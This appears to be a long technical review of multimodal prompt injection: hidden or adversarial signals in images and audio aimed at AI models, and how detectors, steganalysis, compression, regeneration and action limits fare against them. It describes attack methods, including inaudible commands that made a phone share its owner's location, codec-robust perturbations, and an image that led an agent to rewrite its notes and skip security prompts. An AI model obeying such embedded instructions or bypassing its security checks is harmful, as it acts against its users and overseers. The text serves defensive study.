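These results seem to contradict *Render Before Reading*, in which models mostly ignored spoken orders. In that experiment, the trusted instructions were text and only the untrusted material was speech. When a user talks to an agent, trusted instructions and untrusted material both arrive as speech through one microphone, and the model has to tell them apart by voice and meaning.

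Liu and colleagues' detector, CADV, splits the sound into two tracks, one for the main speaker and one for whatever remains. If the second track is loud enough, CADV compares the two voices. If they seem to belong to different people, it transcribes the second track to check for meaningful speech. It blocks the input only if all three checks are positive. CADV reduced the average attack success rate across the ten methods from 49 to 14 per cent.

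The detector needs no prior recording of the owner's voice, so it can't identify who is entitled to give orders. Liu and colleagues mixed harmless requests with background sound from different places, using 200 cases for each. The false alarm rate was 0 to 1.5 per cent in a station, in traffic, on a bus and in a park, but 14 per cent in a cafeteria and 35 per cent in a meeting room, where several people really were talking at once. Asking the user to confirm flagged requests would prevent some commands from being wrongly blocked, but confirming about every third request in a meeting room would quickly become annoying.

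Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CADV could also miss an attacker who replays or clones the owner's voice. It would probably miss AudioHijack too, because that attack adds echoes of the existing sound rather than a second speaker. Nobody has shown that the attention test would detect an overlaid command. Because the two tests detect different traces, a voice agent that handles uploaded recordings and live speech may need both tests.

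### From files to rooms

The figures in the last table come from digitally mixed files. In a real attack, the microphone turns ultrasound into speech, so the 82 per cent for ultrasonic commands depends on how well the simulation imitates a microphone. Liu and colleagues therefore also played attacks through loudspeakers. At half a metre, average success was 69 per cent when the loudspeaker faced the device and 28 per cent when it was turned at a right angle. Ultrasonic attacks weakened most with distance. Foreign-language commands still worked in 10 of 12 trials at 2 to 5 metres, though each of the three models was tested only once at each of four distances.

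They then attacked a Doubao AI smartphone while 20 volunteers used it. The inaudible commands succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. Volunteers often noticed the pulses, and tended to hear the dialect commands as a voice they could not understand. In a separate demonstration in a noisy office, a barely audible command made the phone share its owner's live location with the attacker. The volunteers were all 20 to 40 years old and from the researchers' own laboratory, so the study is weak evidence of how often other people would notice.

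| Attack | Tested on files | Tested through air |
|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack | Only in Liu and colleagues' simulation, 82% | Nearly all of 16 devices, at up to 2–175 cm |
| Carlini and Wagner's perturbations | 100% | None worked |
| AudioHijack | 79–96% on average | Not tested |
| Commands over live speech | 49% on average | 69% facing the device, 28% at a right angle |

The commands that work when played through the air are mostly disguised real speech, and speech recognition is built to cope with rooms, noise and distance. A computed perturbation depends on finer detail, which playback disturbs. AudioHijack's echoes might survive playback better than added noise, but a real room would add its own echoes to the attacker's. For now, the evidence for AudioHijack applies only to uploads and to services that receive sound as data.

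To attack through the air, the attacker must have a loudspeaker near the device at the right moment, which helps defenders. A doctored recording avoids this requirement because the attacker can post it on a website in advance, and it can reach an assistant later when somebody asks for a summary of it.

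## Why detection is harder when the receiver is a general-purpose model

A steganalyser looks for a message that Alice wrote for Bob. An attacker who targets a vision-language or audio-language model may not need a message in that sense at all. There are six reasons to think that this makes the warden's work harder:

1. The signal need not follow any known embedding method.
2. The model can decode it in more than one place.
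3. An instruction may involve no hidden data.
4. Many files contain hidden data that are harmless.
5. The detector may not receive the same pixels or samples as the model.
6. The attacker can design the signal to pass the detector.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven, and the first is weaker than it sounds.

### Signals without a known embedding method

Alice's changes follow a rule so that Bob can read them, but an adversarial perturbation only has to shift the numbers that the image encoder computes, and there are many ways to do that. If the weights for the earlier patch of 588 values all have the same size *w*, an attacker can shift the sum by about 588*w* by changing every value by one step, 147 values by four steps, or 74 values by eight, and each choice leaves different traces.

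*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes such an attack on the encoder. In its example, a small perturbation makes a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. The attack works on several open models.

Steganalysers did surprisingly well on such pictures in the few published experiments. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed using them this way and tried it on tiny images as a proof of concept. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) then tested it on 40,000 ordinary photographs. It used both SPAM and the spatial rich model, along with a version of the latter that gives more weight to pixels an attacker is likely to change. The warden can estimate which pixels those are from the gradients of his own classifier. The table shows the average accuracy on clean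 and altered pictures.

| Attack | SPAM | Rich model | Weighted rich model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step along the gradient | 94.6% | 97.7% | 98.1% |
| Several small steps | 94.1% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| Search for the nearest wrong answer (Deepfool) | 85.2% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| Search for the smallest change (Carlini and Wagner) | 68.7% | 89.5% | 92.9% |

The first two attacks changed each value by at most two steps. Liu and colleagues trained and tested every detector on the same attack, which makes the warden's task much easier.

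*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* removed this advantage by training SRNet on one crude attack and testing it on four. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, SRNet caught 93 to 95 per cent of the altered pictures from each attack. One of the unfamiliar attacks made very small changes, equal in squared error to changing one pixel value in 21 by one step. In SADBench, by contrast, detectors often missed nearly everything when the hiding method was new to them. SRNet may have done better because ordinary attacks alter smooth areas as well as textured ones, and any change stands out in a smooth area.

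Even with a new kind of signal, an attacker must therefore hide it well to defeat a steganalyser, and steganography already has methods for this. When *Stega Glasses* rounded the perturbation to whole pixel values, weighting the possible changes much as HILL and MiPOD do, SRNet still caught 83 to 86 per cent of the pictures. A third method, GINA, also coordinates changes between neighbouring pixels and between colours, and it cut detection to 21 per cent. The chance that a picture would fool both the classifier and the detector rose from 5.9 to 69.9 per cent, although the squared error was more than seven times as large. The attack did not use SRNet's gradients or outputs. But nobody retrained SRNet on the new pictures, and a warden who did might catch more of them.

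These studies all concern image classifiers, so they don't show how well a steganalyser would detect adversarial images aimed at vision-language models, or adversarial sound. Attacks on vision-language models often make larger changes to the image, which should make them easier to detect.

A signal that shifts a model's features does not necessarily make the model follow an instruction. An image can spoil a model's answer without making it say what the attacker wants, so *VisInject* (2026) scores disruption and injection separately across 6,615 pairs of responses. In the tests of Repeat-After-Me, computed perturbations almost never produced the intended tool call.

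### Several places to decode

Malware depends on one extractor, but a general-purpose model can decode a signal in several places. The image encoder may decode it by turning a perturbation into misleading vectors before the language model generates any text. The model may also use a convention it learned in training, such as writing, a foreign language or the rules of a puzzle. Because the convention is public, the attacker doesn't have to arrange it with anyone. An assistant that can run programs may also use a tool to extract hidden data that the model couldn't read itself.

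Ordinary training does not reward a model for reading last digits, so hidden instructions can realistically reach a model without tools only through the encoder or the public conventions.

The same picture can therefore be harmless to one receiver and dangerous to another. For example, perturbations tuned to GPT-4o rarely fooled Claude 3.7. A warden who checks email attachments may not know which assistant will open them or what tools it has, and either may change with the next update.

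### Instructions that hide no data

NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes attacks in which the instruction is given as a picture puzzle. In one, drawings of a printer, a person waving and a globe stand for "print hello world", and the model responds by writing a program that does so. Other puzzles use everyday objects to stand for computer commands that read or delete a file.

Models such as Llama 4 process text and image patches in one sequence from the first layer. A picture of a stop sign and the word "stop" end up as similar vectors, so the model can combine pictures into a sentence much as it combines words. NVIDIA points out that developers train models to solve visual puzzles, which makes this kind of attack more practical.

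If an attacker conveys an instruction through ordinary drawings and saves them in the ordinary way, the file has the same statistics as any other page of icons, so a steganalyser has nothing to find. The relative entropy between the two distributions is zero, and the best possible detection error is 0.5. A search for text also finds nothing, because the picture contains no letters.

But anyone can see the drawings in these attacks, although a user may take them for decoration. The warden can look for them by examining what the picture means rather than its noise. It is also unclear how well the puzzles work in practice. NVIDIA shows demonstrations without success rates, and getting a model to solve a puzzle is easier than getting it to follow the instruction inside when the user has asked for something else. The models NVIDIA discusses are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better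 both at solving the puzzles and at ignoring the instructions in them.

### Hidden data that give no instruction

The opposite case is far more common. Richardson and Kohli reported in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (May 2026) that Google had put its SynthID watermark into more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. The watermark identifies content as made by AI, and people can check for it in the Gemini app.

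According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the version of SynthID for Google's partners puts 136 bits into a 512 by 512 pixel image. That is enough for 17 characters of text, or about 0.0005 bits per pixel, which is less than twice the rate of Alice's instruction. The watermark is easier to detect than her instruction because it has to survive editing and so needs stronger changes to the image. SynthID's detector can also recognise a mark that is too damaged to read.

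Suppose that one picture in ten on a service carries a watermark and one in 100,000 carries a hidden instruction. A perfect detector of hidden data would flag 10,000 harmless pictures for every harmful one, and a real detector would add false alarms. The watermarked pictures do contain hidden data, so the warden has to find out what the data are for, which he can't do without the key if they are encrypted.

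Some artists also perturb their images with tools such as Glaze to stop image generators from learning their style. These perturbations are adversarial because they are computed to mislead a model, so a detector like the one in *Stega Glasses* might flag them, which would be technically correct.

The warden could run each watermark's own detector and set aside any pictures that match. A match can explain an alarm, but it can't show that the watermark is the only signal in the picture. If the warden let all watermarked pictures through, an attacker could start with one from a commercial generator and add a second signal.

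### Different pixels for the detector and the model

Image-scaling attacks depend on a mismatch between the file and the copy that reaches the model, but the same mismatch can occur without scaling. In DolphinAttack, the spoken command forms only when the microphone distorts the ultrasound, so if a warden records the room with a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound, the recording will not contain the command.

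A program that computes a perturbation usually works with fractions, so it may raise a pixel from 154 to 154.4. Saving the picture rounds the value back to 154. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* notes that some classifiers can be fooled by perturbations so weak that rounding destroys enough of them to stop the attack. Researchers who test a detector on the unrounded values may therefore be measuring how well it finds traces that saved pictures don't contain.

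A warden has to decide whether to examine the original file or the copy the model receives. The original may contain last digits that never reach the model, so he learns little about the risk from an alarm about them. The model's copy is more relevant, but it may contain far fewer pixels. Liu and colleagues tested larger photographs because their method does not perform well on very small images. Shrinking also changes the noise, so cover-source mismatch may make a detector trained on full-size photographs less accurate.

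A company that runs its own model can fix this problem more easily than the other five, because it can give the detector exactly what the model receives. An outside warden may have to infer from the model's answers how it processes pictures, as Hu and colleagues did.

### Asking a model to inspect its own input

A model that checks its own input avoids this mismatch because it receives the same numbers when inspecting a picture as when answering questions about it. This should work best when the model can put the signal's meaning into words. For example, a model that can solve a picture puzzle can probably also report that the solution is a command. ScaleGuard similarly uses a model to read the text in shrunken copies of images.

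Sharing an encoder becomes a disadvantage when the attack is a perturbation. If the encoder turns a picture of a tank into vectors that represent an ambulance, the model may well report an ambulance every time it is asked. A second model with a different encoder has a better chance of detecting the error, but this requires a second check on every picture.

The results so far are not encouraging. The self-reflection test missed most of AudioHijack's attacks, though it checked the model's answer rather than the recording. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (2025) reports that a separate image-moderation model did not flag its adversarial images, which is unsurprising because such models screen for violent or explicit pictures. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead looks for signs of an attack in how a model responds.

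If the inspector follows instructions, an attacker can target it too by adding a sentence to the picture that tells it to report the picture as safe. The warden can limit the damage by restricting the inspector to yes-or-no answers and giving it no tools, but the picture still gets through if the inspector wrongly answers that it contains no hidden instructions.

### Attackers who know the detector

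Most detectors do well against attacks that aren't designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know a detector exists, the second knows everything about it, and the third knows how its designers trained it but doesn't have a copy of it.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had claimed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against an attacker who knew everything about them, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

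One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested added an "adversarial" category to a classifier of handwritten digits. It caught 98.5 per cent of altered pictures when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then looked for changes that would make the classifier choose a wrong digit without choosing the new category. They succeeded every time, with changes that were on average only about 10 per cent larger than those needed without the detector. The detector also performed poorly on small colour photographs, which its designers had not claimed it could handle. Even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it, it had to flag 40 per cent of unaltered pictures to catch 70 per cent of attacks.

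An attacker without a copy of the detector can train a substitute on other pictures and make pictures that fool the substitute. Carlini and Wagner found that these pictures also fooled the original detectors, so keeping a detector's weights secret did not protect it.

The same thing happened to a detector based on steganalysis. Liu and colleagues had argued that an attacker couldn't directly optimise against their detector, because it counts patterns of pixels and classifies the counts without a neural network. Counting gives no useful gradient, for the same reason that JPEG rounding gives none. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) replaced the counts with a smooth approximation. It also changed the attack itself. Earlier attacks targeted the classifier and the detector at once, and often used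 most of the allowed change on only one of them. The new attack targets whichever it has not yet fooled and avoids steps that would undo progress on the other.

At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the attack succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time with changes of at most about two and a half steps. The best attack in the original evaluation had succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original classifier with a small neural network that used SPAM features. They expected the rich model's additional features to add little, but did not test this.

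### What a robust detector would imply

There is a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detection. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier.

Suppose that a detector can handle any change of up to 8 steps per value, meaning that it either rejects the altered picture or labels it correctly. Now an attacker alters a photograph of a cat by up to 4 steps. If the detector accepts the picture, its label is correct. If it rejects the picture, a program searches every picture within 4 steps of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts. There must be at least one, because the original photograph is among them. Whatever the program finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the original, so the detector labels it "cat". The program has therefore classified the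 altered picture correctly without rejecting anything. (The argument comes from error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect two errors can correct one.)

The search would take far too long in practice, because a 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values and each can take up to nine levels. But researchers don't know how to make classifiers much more robust by giving them more computing time, and the evidence suggests that the limit is a shortage of training data. A detector that would imply a far better classifier than any known is therefore more likely to have been poorly tested than to be a breakthrough.

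Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any known. One detector was claimed to have 75 per cent accuracy on small colour photographs. By Tramèr's proof, this implies a classifier that is equally accurate against changes half as large as those the detector was claimed to handle. The best known classifier reached 30 per cent against changes of that size. Most of the detectors had been tested only against attacks that were not adapted to them.

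The theorem doesn't rule out detection, and it allows a detector to handle changes twice as large as a classifier can. It applies only if the combined size of two changes is never more than the sum of their separate sizes. The usual way of measuring a patch stuck onto a picture doesn't have this property, so the proof doesn't cover a picture puzzle or a line of text added to a document. The proof also assumes that every picture has one correct label, whereas a vision-language model can give many good answers to the same question.

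### Recent tests and the cost of an attack

The same pattern has since appeared in defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them. Its attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had found success rates near zero for the majority. One defence marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Standard attacks succeeded as rarely as 1 per cent of the time against these two, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. In a contest, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

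These tests used text, so they are only indirect evidence about pictures and sound. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, to find out whether a defence could be broken rather than how much that would take.

The main argument for detectors is that they make attacks take more effort. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) measured how the success of prompt injection depends on the number of attempts. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66 per cent at the largest budget. In a separate comparison, an attacker with 25 queries found a successful injection in 6 of 80 scenarios. A defence that forces an attacker to make hundreds of attempts won't stop a determined one, but it may well deter someone who wants to send the same picture to thousands of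 people with little effort.

The other argument is that real attackers often lack the access these experiments gave them. AudioHijack, for example, needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one, and the attention test still caught most of its adaptive attacks. Keeping the encoder or detector private denies attackers the gradients that many of the strongest attacks depend on.

Secrecy helps less than it seems to, though. *Stega Glasses* evaded SRNet without access to it, and Carlini and Wagner got past detectors by training copies. Repeat-After-Me needed only a commercial model's answers, which anyone with an account can get. An attacker can test pictures on that account for as long as necessary and send the victim only the finished one, so limiting queries at the victim's end does not stop this. The company that sells access to the model is better able to catch the attacker,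 because it can look for accounts that submit hundreds of slightly different versions of the same picture.

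## Removing a hidden signal without detecting it

An active warden alters every file, so he doesn't have to decide which ones are suspicious. He raises no false alarms, but he slightly damages innocent files too. If one picture in 100,000 carries a message, he damages 99,999 others to stop it. An operation is therefore useful only if it damages the hidden signal much more than the rest of the file.

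### Overwriting the last digits

*PixelSteganalysis* (2019) lists the classic operations, which include flipping the last binary digits, overwriting them with noise, and saving the picture again as a JPEG. Flipping all the last digits works poorly because Bob can flip them back. Random digits work much better because they have no connection with Alice's message. Bob gets half of the bits right by chance, and no code or training can help him recover the rest. The overwritten picture has a PSNR of 51 decibels, the same as a picture carrying a full LSB message.

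Alice can respond by using the second-last binary digit, as codes that change pixel values by plus or minus one already do. If the warden overwrites the last two digits, the PSNR falls to 44 decibels. It falls to 38 with three digits and to 32 with four, at which point smooth areas start to look grainy.

These methods do little against a perturbation aimed at a model. Such a perturbation can shift the sums inside an image encoder hundreds of times as far as randomizing the last digits of the pixel values does.

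### Recompressing, resizing and blurring

*Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (Frants and Agaian, 2025) compares operations that a company could apply to every incoming picture. It tests them on 64 pictures made with Pulsar, a program that hides a message in the random choices a diffusion model makes while generating a picture. Each picture is 256 by 256 pixels and carries a hidden message of 8,192 bytes, or one bit per pixel.

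Their own method, ADS, adds a little noise to the picture and then changes it in the direction that most disturbs a diffusion model's reconstruction. A single denoising step turns the result back into a clean-looking picture.

| Operation | Bits wrong | Messages counted as lost | PSNR | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 1.6% | – | 0.3 ms |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 48.5% | 89.1% | 43.4 dB | 1.8 ms |
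| JPEG, quality 70 | 49.3% | 100% | 37.5 dB | 1.7 ms |
| Shrinking to 224 pixels and back | 48.2% | 59.4% | 36.3 dB | 2.0 ms |
| Slight blur | 47.1% | 12.5% | 38.4 dB | 2.1 ms |
| Stronger blur | 49.0% | 100% | 30.4 dB | 2.1 ms |
| One diffusion step without ADS | 47.0% | 7.8% | 50.5 dB | 27.7 ms |
| ADS, colour-aware version | 48.6% | 98.4% | 46.3 dB | 82.9 ms |

The third column is misleading because Frants and Agaian counted a message as received even if up to 48 per cent of its bits were wrong, and guessing gets only 50 per cent wrong. With 47 per cent of the bits wrong and independent errors, even a perfect error-correcting code could deliver only about 170 of the 65,536 bits, which is too few for Alice's instruction. By this measure, the single diffusion step and the slight blur also destroyed the messages, and ADS has little advantage over a JPEG at quality 90, which is about 45 times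 faster. Pulsar was also unreliable before anyone altered the pictures, with 29 per cent of the bits already wrong.

Signals aimed at a model can be harder to remove. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the Repeat-After-Me pictures still worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro about two-thirds of the time after low-quality JPEG compression, probably because the added line of text stayed readable. Resizing can backfire if the attacker has designed the picture to show an instruction when shrunk.

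### Regenerating the picture

A more thorough warden can replace the whole picture with a newly generated one that looks the same. He converts the picture into a set of numbers, adds random noise to them, and has a generative model reconstruct a clean picture from the result. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues for this method as an attack on copyright marks, but a warden can use it too.

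Let Δ be the distance between the marked and unmarked pictures, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and let σ be the strength of the noise. Zhao and colleagues prove that a detector with a false-alarm rate P<sub>FA</sub> then has a missed-detection rate of at least

Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − P<sub>FA</sub>) − *L*Δ/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. *L* measures how much the conversion into numbers magnifies or shrinks the change, and it is 1 if the warden adds the noise directly to the pixels. The generative model can't undo the loss, because it only receives the noisy version.

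Alice's instruction changes about 160 pixels by one step, so Δ is √160 ≈ 12.6. If the warden adds noise of 15 steps to every pixel, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent misses at least 93 per cent of such messages, even if it knows the original picture. For a message that fills the last digit of every pixel, Δ is 724, and the same guarantee would take noise of about 860 steps, though pixel values only go up to 255. The guarantee is therefore practical only for faint signals. But Bob usually doesn't have the original picture, so much less noise is enough to stop him from reading the message.

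Zhao and colleagues tested four watermarks on 500 photographs and 500 generated pictures. Detectors found every mark before the attack. Regeneration removed more than 99 per cent of the marks made by three of the methods, which change pictures only slightly (a PSNR of around 40 decibels). The fourth, StegaStamp, changes pictures much more (28 decibels), and only a diffusion model with a lot of added noise removed it effectively. Tree-Ring, a different kind of mark, also resisted removal well. It makes an image generator produce a slightly different picture instead of adding a faint pattern to a finished one.

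Robinette, Moyer and Johnson (2023), in *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*, tested regeneration against pictures hidden inside other pictures, using 1,000 pairs of 32-by-32-pixel images. The table gives the PSNR of the recovered secret and of the visible picture. The warden wants a low value for the secret and a high value for the visible picture.

| Hiding method | Secret before | Secret after noise alone | Secret after diffusion | Picture after noise alone | Picture after diffusion |
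|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSB replacement | 29.2 dB | 8.4 dB | 8.6 dB | 21.8 dB | 26.2 dB |
| Network adapted to the cover | 29.2 dB | 13.3 dB | 11.5 dB | 21.1 dB | 24.9 dB |
| UDH | 26.8 dB | 11.4 dB | 7.0 dB | 22.0 dB | 26.7 dB |

The noise does more than the diffusion model to destroy the secret, and the model mainly repairs the picture afterwards. When Robinette and colleagues left out the noise, the secret was still recognisable at some settings. An earlier sanitiser by the same group, *SUDS* (2023), rebuilds the picture with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. It also removed the secrets but blurred the pictures more in this comparison.

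A PSNR of 25 to 27 decibels still means a typical pixel value is wrong by 12 to 15 steps. Larger pictures of 128 by 128 pixels scored slightly higher, at 28 to 29 decibels, but took about two seconds each. All three studies measured how closely the cleaned picture resembles the original. They didn't test whether a vision-language model can still answer questions about it, which matters more to a company that runs an assistant.

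### Filtering and re-encoding sound

Robinette and colleagues also hid sentences from *Twelfth Night* in 250 short recordings and regenerated the sound with a diffusion model trained on music. Bob could read every bit before the sound was regenerated. Afterwards, 49 per cent of the bits were wrong for LSB replacement and 44 per cent for spread spectrum. If the errors are independent, Alice can still get a message through with spread spectrum by sending each bit 600 times, because Bob can then take a majority vote and be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

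Filters take less computation, but they have to remove much of the audio to work. The table shows how often a 16-bit message arrived intact when Brulec and colleagues compared DeltaMark and AudioSeal with WavMark, another neural watermark.

| Processing | DeltaMark | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Removing everything above 750 Hz | 36.6% | 3.0% | 71.8% |
| Removing everything below 1,500 Hz | 13.8% | 0.5% | 100% |
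| EnCodec at 24 kbit/s, once | 84.0% | 65.0% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kbit/s, four times | 24.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 3 kbit/s, once | 4.1% | 0% | 0% |

Most WavMark messages survived a filter that cut frequencies above 750 hertz. Such a filter makes speech very muffled, since even a telephone call keeps frequencies up to about 3,400 hertz. A neural codec removed the messages completely, but it also loses some sound quality, probably most at the low bitrates that remove hidden messages best.

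Neural codecs also stopped a perturbation aimed at a model. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes a noise that makes Qwen2-Audio write the words "Hey Qwen" in its answer. Without processing, the noise worked every time. After EnCodec at 24 kilobits a second it worked half the time, and at 12 or below it never did. Noise reduction only lowered the rate to 70 per cent. When the researchers played the noise through a laptop and recorded it with a phone, EnCodec stopped it at every bitrate. The strongest noise reduction and a 20 per cent change of sample rate each stopped it too. These figures come from about ten attempts with one short phrase, and the attacker had not prepared for any of these defences.

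### Senders who know the channel

An attacker who expects a particular operation can include it when computing the signal. In *Attacker's Noise*, the computed noise never worked when played through the air until the researchers randomly removed frequency bands during the computation, which raised its success rate to 70 per cent. When they also added background noise, it worked every time. Playback therefore doesn't stop computed perturbations as reliably as older experiments suggested.

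*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) does the same for compression. Its attack, CodecAttack, changes the numbers that EnCodec uses to represent a recording instead of changing the samples directly. In the later part of the search, it compresses the sound at every second step with the real Opus encoder, which many messaging apps and internet calls use, at a randomly chosen bitrate. To get a usable gradient, it treats the encoder as if it had left the sound unchanged.

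The table shows how often Qwen2-Audio, acting as a bank's voice agent, produced the attacker's exact sentence after compression at 128 kilobits per second. The comparison attack had the same training and strength but changed the audio samples directly.

| Compression | CodecAttack | Changes to the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, not used in the search | 88% | 24% |
| AAC, not used in the search | 2% | 0% |

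CodecAttack succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time across three models and three tasks after Opus compression at moderate bitrates. It works because a codec uses most of its bits for low frequencies, and 88 per cent of the perturbation's energy lies below 4,000 hertz. Similarly, Brulec and colleagues found that EnCodec at 24 kilobits a second kept 46 per cent of DeltaMark's learned watermark pattern but only 24 per cent of random noise of the same strength.

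At 16 kilobits a second, compression still cut the attack's success on another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, from 82 to 36 per cent in the banking task. The attacker also needs a copy of the target model, and recordings made for one of the three models didn't work on the others. The change to the recording is also large, only about 5.8 decibels weaker than the recording itself, or about half its amplitude. Much of that may come from EnCodec, which leaves a difference about 9 decibels weaker than the speech even without an attack.

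### Detail that somebody needs

An operation can't remove a signal that looks like legitimate content without removing that content too. A written instruction to a model has the same strokes and contrast as the text on an invoice, so any blur that makes the instruction unreadable also makes the invoice unreadable.

The proof by Zhao and colleagues also implies that the warden's noise can erase faint detail, because it applies to any two pictures that are equally close together. Suppose a small spot on a medical scan covers 16 pixels and is 3 steps brighter than its surroundings. The distance between the scans with and without it is √(16 × 9) = 12, slightly less than the distance Alice's message creates. After noise of 15 steps per pixel, no doctor or program could tell the two scans apart with a detection error below 0.34. A generative model may then make the result look sharp, which is worse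 than a visibly noisy scan because nobody can see that information is missing.

Small print has strong contrast and survives noise better, but resizing damages it. A letter 10 pixels high is only 5 pixels high after the picture shrinks by half, and enlarging the picture again doesn't restore the gaps between the letter's strokes. In sound, according to *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), compression, filtering and noise weaken perturbations but may also degrade the speech and add delay.

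For such files, the warden could keep the original for people and give the model a cleaned copy, as long as the model's task doesn't depend on the fine detail.

### Choosing the operation at random

If an attacker prepares for a known operation, the warden can choose at random from several operations for each file. The attacker then needs a signal that survives all of them, which usually means making it stronger and easier to notice.

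Choosing among similar codecs is unlikely to help much, because CodecAttack already accounts for random bitrates and survived MP3 compression without having trained on it. Similarly, *Attacker's Noise* reports that random shifts in time stopped the attack only until the attacker included them in the computation. Roh and colleagues mention randomised processing as a possible defence but didn't test it, and they expect it to involve trade-offs against an attacker who adapts.

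The operations would have to differ enough that one signal can't easily survive them all, and even then a random choice can be worse than a fixed one. If a service picked Opus or AAC with equal chance, CodecAttack would succeed on Qwen2-Audio about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent if the service always used AAC. But the service can't know in advance that AAC is the better choice, because on Qwen2.5-Omni the attack still succeeds 66 per cent of the time after AAC. The service could instead process each recording with both codecs and carry out an action only if the model outputs the same one both times. The attack would then have to survive both codecs, though every request would take twice the computing power.

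Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. If a signal survives random processing 2 per cent of the time, an attacker who uploads it 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Random processing therefore works best with a limit on how often somebody can try.

### Limiting what a received file can cause

Some signals will get through any of these operations, so a service also has to limit the harm they can do. It can, for example, show users the processed picture instead of the file they uploaded, which Trail of Bits recommends even for command-line tools. This preview exposes text that appears only after shrinking, but not a perturbation, because the perturbed picture still looks like an ordinary photograph. It is also useless when an agent processes documents with nobody watching.

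Restricting the model's actions works against any kind of signal. The weakest version is an instruction in the prompt, because the model sometimes follows the instruction in the picture instead. Chen and colleagues found that telling models to use tools only at the user's request helped a lot on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 but hardly at all on GPT-5.5.

Asking the user to confirm an action adds a second obstacle. In the AudioHijack tests, attempts to steal calendar entries succeeded least often on Voxtral Mini, which often requested confirmation before sending an email, though it was not required to.

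A program outside the model can require the user's approval before the model acts. For example, once an agent has opened a file from a stranger, the program could block every email and payment until the user approves each one. The request should show the actual recipient and content, because the attacker's instruction may have influenced any summary the model writes. If a picture makes the model attempt a harmful action 47 per cent of the time and users wrongly approve one such request in ten, the attack succeeds in about 5 per cent of cases. Users who get requests all day will probably approve more of them without reading, so the program should ask only about actions that could do real harm.

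Those actions aren't always easy to identify. In Chen and colleagues' attack on OpenClaw, the picture only made the assistant overwrite a file of notes about its tools. A later message asked it to download and run a program, and the altered notes led it to skip its security prompts. An agent's notes and settings therefore need the same protection as its email account.
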